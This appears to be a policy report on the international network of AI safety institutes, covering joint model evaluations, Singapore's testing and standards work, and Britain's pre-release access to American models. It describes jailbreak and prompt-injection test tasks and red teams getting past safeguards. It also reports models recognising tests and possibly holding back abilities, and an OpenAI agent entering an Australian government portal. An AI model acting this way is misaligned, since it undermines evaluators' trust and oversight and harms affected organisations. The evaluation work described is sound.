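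After the teams aligned their settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, which means the first set-up had caused more than half of the model's apparent errors. The other two teams had reported margins of error of only about half a point, which would have given readers no warning of a problem this large. With a pass mark of 92 per cent, the model would have failed under Singapore's first set-up and passed in Britain and the United States.

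The teams also got different scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, but a bug wasn't the cause. Britain's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the American institute's 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason first and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. All three scores are valid, but they measure different things. The British score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, and the American one is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, which matters more if the worry is a skilled attacker.

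The American institute ran the third benchmark alone, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute wrote all the examples of step-by-step reasoning in its prompts in English, which may explain some of the gap.

### The second test: ten languages and an unreliable grader

The next exercise, which members presented at the Paris summit in February 2025, addressed the language problem. Singapore and Japan led the main strand. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). A third model graded every answer as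 acceptable or not. People who knew the languages then graded the answers too, and their grades were used as the final result.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that on average 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, and none was more than about 15 per cent below it. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them safely.

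The automatic grader's record matters more for future tests, because machine grading makes large tests cheap. It disagreed with the human graders on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15.0 per cent). In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning and then helped anyway, and the automatic grader accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and recommended a lawyer. The automatic grader accepted this answer, but the human grader rejected it.

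Human graders also judged answers differently. The Canadian who graded the Cantonese answers read the instructions as allowing an answer that explained how to fake a video of a public figure, because it included a warning, but thought this rule was questionable. Graders elsewhere rejected similar answers, so some of the differences between languages may come from the graders.

Translation also caused problems. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. A prompt about copying *The Waste Land* was not a valid test for a grader who applied Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

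Britain led a smaller strand on hacking skills. The tests covered 40 tasks in English and Korean and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, each run ten times. The Network's summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), gives no scores for this strand, but says that agreeing on prompts and software beforehand saved time compared with the pilot. It also warns against taking any of the results as a sign that a model is unsafe or fit for release.

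### The third test: agents

In July 2025 the Network published its largest exercise, on agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants. The United States is not among them, although the British-led strand used American code for one of its benchmarks.

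Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of personal data, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent would read, or requests so vague that a careless agent could send private data to the wrong person. The stronger of the two agents passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the weaker one about 23 per cent.

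The weaker agent did not necessarily do harm in the 77 per cent of cases it failed, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools on a vague request. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A single pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and the French team recommended reporting each type of task separately.

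The same mixture can make an incompetent model look safe. The weaker agent protected sensitive information eight points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to the agent's difficulty following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. French graders had seen a small example of this in the second test, where a model should have avoided a coded question about space travel. The model misread the code as a harmless question about the world's largest country, and passed.

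Machine grading worked less well for agents than for conversations. The better of two grading models disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent.

In the other strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two downloadable models on hacking puzzles, varying one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the results most. In one set of runs, the better model succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on the easier benchmark and 10.5 per cent on the harder one. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), hardly helped.

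Many failures were at least partly the testers' fault. In one puzzle, the agents were instructed to open encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed because of this. Another puzzle depended on a download that worked in an ordinary browser but not in the test environment, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Seah and colleagues think that a more capable model would have worked around most of them, so the scores are probably too low by an unknown amount.

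The write-up reports one result inconsistently. In the detailed analysis, Model E did worse as its "temperature", a setting for randomness, went up, while Model F hardly changed. The list of key findings at the end swaps the two models.

### The guidance of July 2026

The Network completed its best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The document is for independent evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring. It takes them through roughly these steps:

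1. Write down what the test is for and exactly what it measures, before running anything.
2. Choose benchmarks that measure it. Read some of the questions, and avoid benchmarks on which all strong models score alike or that the model may have seen in training.
3. Fix the prompts, settings and scoring. Scoring must be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do.
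4. Try out prompts on one part of the questions and report results only from another part.
5. Start with small runs. Keep complete logs, with the model version, the provider and all settings.
6. Read transcripts for bugs, for cheating and for signs that the model has recognised a test. Check a sample of the automatic grades against human ones.

Much of this seems to respond to problems in the joint tests. With steps 3 and 5, the testers would have noticed Singapore's missing points on GSM8K early, and with step 6 they would have found the misnamed file.

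Step 4 guards against choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same questions. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score is partly reporting luck, because one of the twenty will happen to suit those questions. The document suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. With 200 questions, that could mean 4, 150 and 46. But if a model gets 80 per cent of 46 questions right, the sampling error is about 12 points either way, which is larger than the gap that prompted the investigation in the pilot. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. Evaluators with small benchmarks will have to accept either a biased result or a wide margin of error.

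The document builds on a draft by the American institute, NIST AI 800-2. According to ExecutiveGov, the last of that draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The Network's text has no such section and puts the interpretation of results out of scope. It also leaves out agents, safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. So it removes only part of the vagueness that Schwab and colleagues found in most rules on evaluation. An evaluator can now choose and run a benchmark properly but still has no agreed score at which a model fails.

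The Network says it also does not know which steps an evaluator should skip when money is short, or how to measure whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. As of February 2026, members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm, how much evaluators should publish, or how to test a complete product and not just the model inside it. Singapore, Canada and France have each since published a paper on one of these questions. In its paper, Canada argues for openness, with exceptions for details that could help someone build a weapon or break into a system. The Network plans to focus on agents next.

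### What each institute brings

The members' roles in the joint tests give a rough idea of who has engineers to spare.

| Member | First test, 2024 | Second test, February 2025 | Third test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran tests | Co-led and ran the language strand | Led and ran the fraud and data strand |
| United Kingdom | Ran tests | Led and ran the hacking strand | Led and helped run the hacking strand |
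| United States | Ran tests | Commented on the hacking strand | Not listed |
| Japan | Gave input | Co-led the language strand, repeated the Japanese tests | Checked the English grading |
| Australia | Gave input | Repeated the Mandarin tests | Helped run the hacking strand |
| European Union | Gave input | Commented on the hacking strand | Helped run the hacking strand |
| France | Gave input | Supplied a hacking benchmark | Repeated the fraud and data tests on another model |
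| South Korea | Gave input | Translated hacking tasks | Tested the effect of model size and temperature |
| Canada | Gave input | Graded Cantonese and Farsi | Graded Farsi, analysed hacking results |
| Kenya | Gave input | Took part in the language strand | Wrote ten fraud tasks, analysed hacking results |

Singapore and Britain ran most of the testing, and the other members mainly supplied languages, checks and analysis. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the Network dependent on two institutes. A country without its own testing software could still add something that neither institute had, as Kenya did with its fraud tasks.

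The members differ more in their legal powers. The EU's AI Office can compel developers, while UK AISI and CAISI depend on developers' cooperation. A shared method could let an institute without such powers, such as Singapore's or Canada's, produce results that the AI Office would trust enough to act on, but it wouldn't give that institute any of the AI Office's powers.

On 3 December 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a further $2 million for the country's institute to fund research on cyber defences and AI-enabled attacks, as Global News (2026) reported. Days earlier, an attack on a government export-control system had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. The sum would pay for a modest research team, and Solomon did not name testing models before release among its purposes.

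### Britain and Canada

Pairs of members can share material that the full network of ten can't. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a May 2024 agreement between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out joint work on security standards that each country could recognise, regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and test methods, and more information sharing. Sensitive reports may go through the Five Eyes, the two countries' intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

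That channel helps with the problem described in the Canadian paper. An evaluator who learns how to get past a model's safeguards shouldn't publish the method, but a close ally's testers may need it. The partnership also creates an inner circle within the Network, because five of the ten members, including France, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, are neither Five Eyes countries nor the European Commission.

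The two governments have promised less on joint testing. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement names no model, budget or date.

### Whether developers use the methods

The Network's accounts of its work give no example of a developer that has adopted its methods. Industry representatives attended the meetings in San Diego and Seoul, but UK AISI's reports on them mention no company that agreed to follow the guidance. The guidance contains no request that companies do so, since it is written for independent evaluators and the organisations that rely on them.

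The joint tests put little pressure on developers. Nearly all the models were downloadable, so the institutes didn't need the companies' permission and got no promises from them. The second report names Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but calls them Model A and Model B when it gives the scores, and the third doesn't name its models at all. Anonymity probably made it easier for ten governments to agree to publish, but customers and journalists can't use the results to press Mistral or Google for a fix. Vij and colleagues do advise developers, for example, to train and test with material originally written in each language rather than translated from English, and they admit that developers may already know about some of the problems.

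The methods are more likely to reach companies through the evaluators they hire, or through European rules. The Network's guidance notes that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A developer subject to that requirement could use the guidance to meet it, whether or not its home government cares about the Network.

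## Singapore: a small state that seeks influence through tests and standards

Singapore has about six million people and no frontier developer, yet it did about as much of the Network's joint testing as Britain. Beyond the work of its AI Safety Institute, the government has since 2022 released testing software, hosted meetings where American and Chinese researchers agree on research priorities, and written guidance with other small states. Much of this comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the country's digital industry.

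### What ministers want from it

On 17 September 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, compared AI with civil aviation. She wrote that thousands of standards and regulations keep aircraft safe, and that neither passengers nor crew would board without such assurances. According to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, she expects AI to need something similar eventually and wants Singapore to build the safeguards while it adopts the technology.

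Five days later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced Singapore's support for the Call. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, Teo added that practical work must also back international cooperation. She gave the institute as an example and found it "encouraging" that OpenAI had highlighted the institute in an article on safety standards.

Ministers also have a commercial aim. In The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026), Teo's colleague Tan Kiat How compares the plan to Singapore's rise as a financial centre, which depended on foreign firms' confidence in the country and not on a large home market. The Economic Development Board, which courts foreign investors, makes the same pitch in *Singapore grows AI ecosystem for real world deployment*, advertising frameworks that the government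 writes with industry "rather than taking a top-down regulatory approach". This aim gives the government a reason to keep its standards acceptable to the companies it wants to attract.

In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo said that policymakers must eventually turn safety science into "operable guardrails", which would often mean standards, regulations and laws. But she worried that badly aimed rules would give citizens "a false promise" of protection.

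### The institute and the companies it works with

The institute dates from 2024. It develops ways to test models for data leaks, cybersecurity threats, fraud and harmful content, and checks whether safeguards still work in languages other than English, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Other governments' testers were the main users of this work in the Network's exercises.

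Frontier developers have their own reason to want the language tests, since they sell the same models in Jakarta and Bangkok and may have few staff who can read the answers. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google DeepMind is working on multilingual safety benchmarks with IMDA and MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. Google and three Singapore government bodies have also run a trial of AI agents on tasks such as software testing and social assistance, and published the findings together. These are the clearest cases of a frontier developer using Singapore's testing work, although neither shows that Google changed a model because of it.

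Singapore has had less success in getting access to frontier models for safety testing. In June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft agreed to develop tests together, but on access they agreed only to explore ways of getting it. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) links the agreement to worldwide concern about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them.

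An agreement with Anthropic, which opened an office in Singapore that October, covers technical exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response. It gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Singapore organisations can apply to use Anthropic's latest released models to test their own cybersecurity. This is useful for a bank's security team, for example, but the access comes too late to influence the decision to release a model.

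### AI Verify: one test from design to result

IMDA launched AI Verify in 2022 and made it free, open-source software a year later. It helps a company check its AI system against eleven principles, such as fairness, robustness and transparency. For some principles, the company answers questions about its procedures and supplies supporting documents, while for others the software tests the model itself.

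In a hypothetical fairness test, a bank uses a model to approve loans and wants to know whether it treats two groups of customers alike. The bank chooses to measure the share of reliable borrowers whom the model wrongly rejects. It gives the software the model and a set of past loans with known outcomes. The model rejects 60 of the 600 reliable borrowers in the first group (10 per cent) and 36 of the 200 in the second (18 per cent). The software reports the gap, the bank adjusts the model, and a second run shows rates of 11 and 13 per cent.

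The bank found a real problem and fixed most of it, but AI Verify has no pass mark of its own to define how large a gap is too large. The bank could also have left the model unchanged and described the first result more favourably. The model had accepted 90 per cent of reliable borrowers in one group and 82 per cent in the other. The bank could have reported that the second group's rate was 91 per cent of the first's, which sounds close to equal.

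The original AI Verify toolkit was built for models that sort cases or predict numbers from tables and images. It could not test large language models, so IMDA released a separate tool for them, Project Moonshot, in 2024. AI Verify best suits banks, insurers and other firms that use AI, and a frontier developer could ignore it without losing anything.

IMDA's newer guidance on agents is also for the firms that deploy them. In CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*, Teo gave the example of a shopping agent that reads malicious instructions on a website and makes purchases its owner never wanted. Under the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, the firm deploying the agent would limit what it can access, require a person to approve risky actions, test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards. The framework could affect developers indirectly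 if enough customers refuse to buy agents that lack an approval step or a usable log. Developers also help write this kind of guidance. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI contributed to Singapore's governance framework.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also lists people from the British, French, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but nobody from the American one. Singapore brought Chinese researchers into a discussion with Western testers, which the Network could not do because it has no Chinese member. Everyone took part as an individual,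 so no company or government committed itself to anything.

A committee of eight academics wrote the first draft of the Singapore Consensus, drawing on Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report and on existing research agendas, including those of UK AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants then commented over several rounds, and the committee kept the points of broad agreement. This method probably favours topics that no one objects to. It also makes the document's influence on developers hard to detect, because a company that follows the Consensus may just be following its own earlier agenda.

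The writers sorted the topics into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers measuring harm, making the measurements repeatable, and building secure facilities where outsiders can audit a model without being able to steal it.
- Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it that way and verifying the result.
- Control covers monitoring systems after release, intervening when they misbehave, and preparing society for failures.

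The boundaries between the areas depend on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to control if the system is only the language model, and to development if the system also includes the filter. The published caption gives different area numbers for this example, apparently by mistake. The areas classify research by function and do not rank it by urgency, so they offer little help to a funder with money for one project.

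The 2026 edition is more useful in this respect. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also grouped the most urgent research under seven policy headings. For biological weapons, they want studies of how much a model helps an attacker, and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. For downloadable models, they want pre-release tests in which testers retrain the model to do harm. Participants came from 13 countries and included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as the American developers.

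Competitors attend partly because of "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that a company can share with little harm to its competitive position. Boeing and Airbus share safety information for the same reason. Risk thresholds were the first example in 2025. In July 2026, the shared thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul were still on the list of research topics.

Both editions exclude policy research. Bengio and colleagues admit that this leaves a gap, because existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

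### Small states and ASEAN

Singapore has more influence over the wording of other governments' guidance. In 1992 it founded the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations with more than 100 members. Through the group's digital programme, Digital FOSS, Singapore and Rwanda launched the *AI Playbook for Small States* in September 2024. The playbook collects members' experience of carrying out AI policies with little money and few specialists. It is for officials and is mainly about using AI well at home, which is probably what most of them need. Being able to write a sensible contract for an AI service gives a ministry some protection, but no say in how OpenAI trains a model.

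Singapore's influence is clearest in the guide to AI governance and ethics that the ten members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organisation, endorsed in February 2024. The guide has the same four main parts as Singapore's earlier Model AI Governance Framework: internal governance, the level of human involvement, the management of operations, and communication with the people affected. ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI in 2025. Both texts are voluntary and are meant mainly for organisations that build or use AI in the region. Malaysia has also led on safety cooperation, promoting a regional AI safety network when it chaired ASEAN in 2025.

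A common regional text could still matter to a frontier developer later, although none of the guides makes testing compulsory. ASEAN countries have well over 600 million people between them, and if several governments required the same tests, the requirement would cover a market that few companies would want to leave.

### What OpenAI credits

OpenAI published the article that pleased Teo, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September 2026. The company proposed international technical standards, especially for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to build on the existing AI safety institutes and mentioned bodies in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan,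 South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* also includes Singapore in a list of countries. Neither account reports OpenAI crediting the Singapore institute with a particular test, tool or finding.

Teo was right that OpenAI had mentioned the institute, but a place on a list of ten is weak evidence of influence. The list also includes Germany and India, neither of which belongs to the Network in its own right. OpenAI also had reasons to be friendly. In May it had launched a partnership with Teo's ministry, and it presented the partnership as support for Singapore's national AI strategy (OpenAI, 2026).

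The proposal also differs from the Call, whose signatories, Wong among them, wanted mandatory testing before release. According to InfoCom, OpenAI did not intend its standards as a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release checks or model approval, and would leave each government to decide whether to put them into law. One section of OpenAI's article is headed "The United States should lead". OpenAI welcomed institutes like Singapore's as contributors to a common method, but its plan gives them no power to stop a release.

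### A seat without a veto

Komaitis (2026) argues in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that too few institutions can test frontier models independently, so governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence that regulation requires. He proposes building capability from the bottom up, with many expert bodies connected by common standards, much as different organisations run different parts of the internet. This supports the case for Singapore's approach, because a small state with good engineers would have more influence in such a system than its population suggests.

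Some evidence suggests that Singapore's work on tests and standards has brought it influence. Singapore led tests in a network that includes the United States and the European Union. At a conference in October 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited Singapore's institute as a model for the basic safety infrastructure that every country should build. Singapore's research meeting attracts people from rival companies and rival powers. A country of its size would probably not get this much attention just by signing statements.

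One objection to this strategy is that it gives Singapore a part in discussions but no power to block anything. Singapore's dealings with developers mostly support this objection. Britain and the United States have arrangements to evaluate models before release, while Singapore is still seeking such access. It is also unclear whether testing skill earned Singapore its agreements. Work with Australia's institute is central to a memorandum that Anthropic signed with Canberra in March (Anthropic 2026), and Anthropic's *Opening our Tokyo office* describes a memorandum with Japan's institute, although both countries had smaller roles than Singapore in the joint tests. Anthropic seems to offer similar agreements to several friendly governments with attractive markets.

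Singapore's skill in testing did not protect it from the American licensing order of June 2026 either. A member of parliament asked what the government would do to protect access to frontier models from further restrictions. Teo's ministry described such access as "helpful for specific use cases", such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026).

A veto is a rather high bar, because UK AISI cannot block a release either. Early access is a more useful comparison, since a tester who sees a model before release can report a flaw while it is still easy to fix. Singapore's strategy also depends on tests remaining informative. Bengio and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which found that a Claude model mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned it was. If such behaviour spreads, countries that rely on testing for their standing will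 have less to offer.

On 13 October 2026 K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his government and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. This request did not require access to unreleased models. In June an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI identified the breach in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, by an email to a public mailbox.

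Two days later OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, promised to alert affected bodies in Singapore immediately once the company was confident that an incident had occurred. The Straits Times noted that he set no deadline. Lehane also said OpenAI does this "right now", so the promise may not have changed its practice. In the Australian case, an immediate alert would have shortened the wait after OpenAI identified the breach, but not the weeks before that.

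Lehane said that OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set "an actual timeline", and that governments should decide their own deadlines. Singapore could therefore put a deadline into law. A duty to report within, say, 72 hours would be a small burden for a developer compared with losing its business there, and OpenAI has committed $300 million to the country. The institute's engineers could help the government judge whether the reports were complete, but the duty would come from Singapore's power to make law.

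## The United Kingdom's institute and its access to American models

Britain already has the early access that Singapore is seeking. UK AISI tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before the public can use them, although no British law requires companies to provide them. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the institute until American officials had checked them. The British government spent the next few weeks trying to reverse this.

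### How the institute gets a model, and what it gives in return

The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A test goes roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the institute a version of the model before release, in some cases with the safeguards switched off.
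2. The institute's staff measure what the model can do. With the safeguards off, they learn what a criminal could get from the model after finding a way past its protections.
3. A red team, whose members play the attacker, tries to get past the safeguards.
4. The institute tells the company what it found. The company tries to fix the flaws and reports back.
5. The institute publishes some of its findings, in recent cases within days or weeks of the launch.

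In return for early access, a developer gets testing that it would find hard to buy. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026 in The Indian Express, reports that the institute has roughly 100 employees. Some come from British intelligence agencies and presumably know things about weapons and hostile states that a company can't learn by hiring graduates. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for the equivalent American agency. Staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, which make it safer for a company to share an unreleased model but harder for outsiders to know what the institute found.

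The clearest example of the early warning the British government gets is a test called Zero Energy. The institute and a security firm, SpecterOps, spent five months building a simulated company network that follows good defensive practice. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, it had no weak spot planted for the model to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

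The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. British officials could still act on the findings. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, saw them before publication. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to disconnect from the internet any system that didn't need it.

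### Whether the findings change the products

The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems, report back to the institute and "actually strengthen their system with us". His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

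Davies is well placed to know, but he works for the institute and was describing a routine. His account doesn't show which flaws companies fixed, whether the fixes kept working, or whether anyone delayed a launch because of them.

The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. TRT Haber reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company released the model after the institute's tests with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and an extra security review for wider access.

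The order of events is right, but OpenAI had its own reasons to tighten the safeguards. It had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the level at which its own rules are strictest. The institute's results supported that rating but may not have prompted it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi's commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that after noticing the models had become easier to jailbreak, it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI doesn't say in that passage who noticed.

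The system card appeared four days after the tests ended. That left enough time to tighten a filter or restrict access to a riskier version, but hardly enough to retrain a model. Any changes prompted by the November tests were therefore probably to the safeguards around the model rather than the model itself. The institute may have reported other flaws earlier, which would have given OpenAI more time to address them.

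There is decent evidence that companies act on the institute's findings in general, but the public facts about GPT-6.2 don't establish that the institute caused a particular change. To settle the question, a company would have to publish a general description of the flaw, say who found it, describe what the company changed and report a second test. Companies could do this without helping attackers.

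The tests also have a technical weakness, because a model that recognises a test may hold back its abilities. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Zvi saw hints in some of the institute's work that the model might have held back. That can't have mattered much on Zero Energy, where the model succeeded every time, but when a model scores badly on a test, the institute has to ask whether it could have done better.

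### One withheld model and a reported request

The American government had already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models once, with the licensing order of June 2026. In July, British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited recent American restrictions as a warning. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that without a plan the country risked losing access "at the whim of its partners".

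The June order does not seem to have disrupted the institute's own work much. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the institute had never missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model until September. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing.

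Anthropic launched the successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. In its announcement, the company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access to domestic and international partners.

The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had withheld the model from the institute. On 9 September Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about this in Parliament. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said that it could also provide solutions. A Cabinet Office spokesperson gave a more specific defence in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, saying that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before, ahead of its public release.

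The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, made the same point when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The institute had therefore lost its privileged position, but Anthropic had not singled it out.

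On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had met Donald Trump in New York two days earlier and had used his trip to the United Nations to promote the institute as a leader in AI safety.

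The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed its position. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the Trump administration.

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced the next day that the institute would keep its access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models.

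### What rests on unnamed sources

Anthropic announced the restriction on Mythos 5.1, de Zoete confirmed that it applied to the institute, and Narayan announced the continued access. The account of the White House's role, however, comes mostly from unnamed officials.

Politico attributed the request to unnamed sources. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the following day and that a senior American official defended the policy to Politico. Officials on opposite sides of a dispute had little reason to invent the same request, so it very probably happened. Its exact wording and date are less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment to the first reporters who asked.

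Whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 is less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the cause, while Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg's account in NDTV Profit. Anthropic's announcement mentioned coordination with the American government, which fits LBC's version. But the request can't have been the cause if it came after 1 September, because Anthropic had already made its decision by then. British officials initially told the Financial Times that the decision suggested a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

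The American official described the review as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", yet OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at almost the same time that Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. American officials may have already finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra, in which case both companies followed the same policy. Or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. Business Standard, carrying Bloomberg's report, calls it a change of policy.

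The reversal is better documented on the British side than on the American one. When Reuters asked about the Telegraph's report, spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Narayan spoke of working with Washington to "retain" access. That wording is consistent with the British government's record, since it had never confirmed losing access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

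### The two governments' reasons

The senior American official gave Politico a practical reason, which was that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. This reason has some merit. A model that can find unknown software flaws can find them in American government systems, and officials would like to repair those flaws before other people learn about them. Every additional organisation with early access is another possible source of leaks, even if it belongs to a close ally.

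Mint infers that Washington may worry about foreign governments having powerful models before American officials have assessed them. This inference follows naturally from the stated policy. The official also said that the companies were American, which sounds more like a claim of ownership than a security argument.

American officials' asking for the first look doesn't formally exclude the British, but the time before a release is short. The institute began its November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra seven days before OpenAI published the system card. If American officials had needed one more week and OpenAI had kept its launch date, the institute would have started on launch day. It could still have warned British organisations, but any advice to OpenAI about the release would have come too late.

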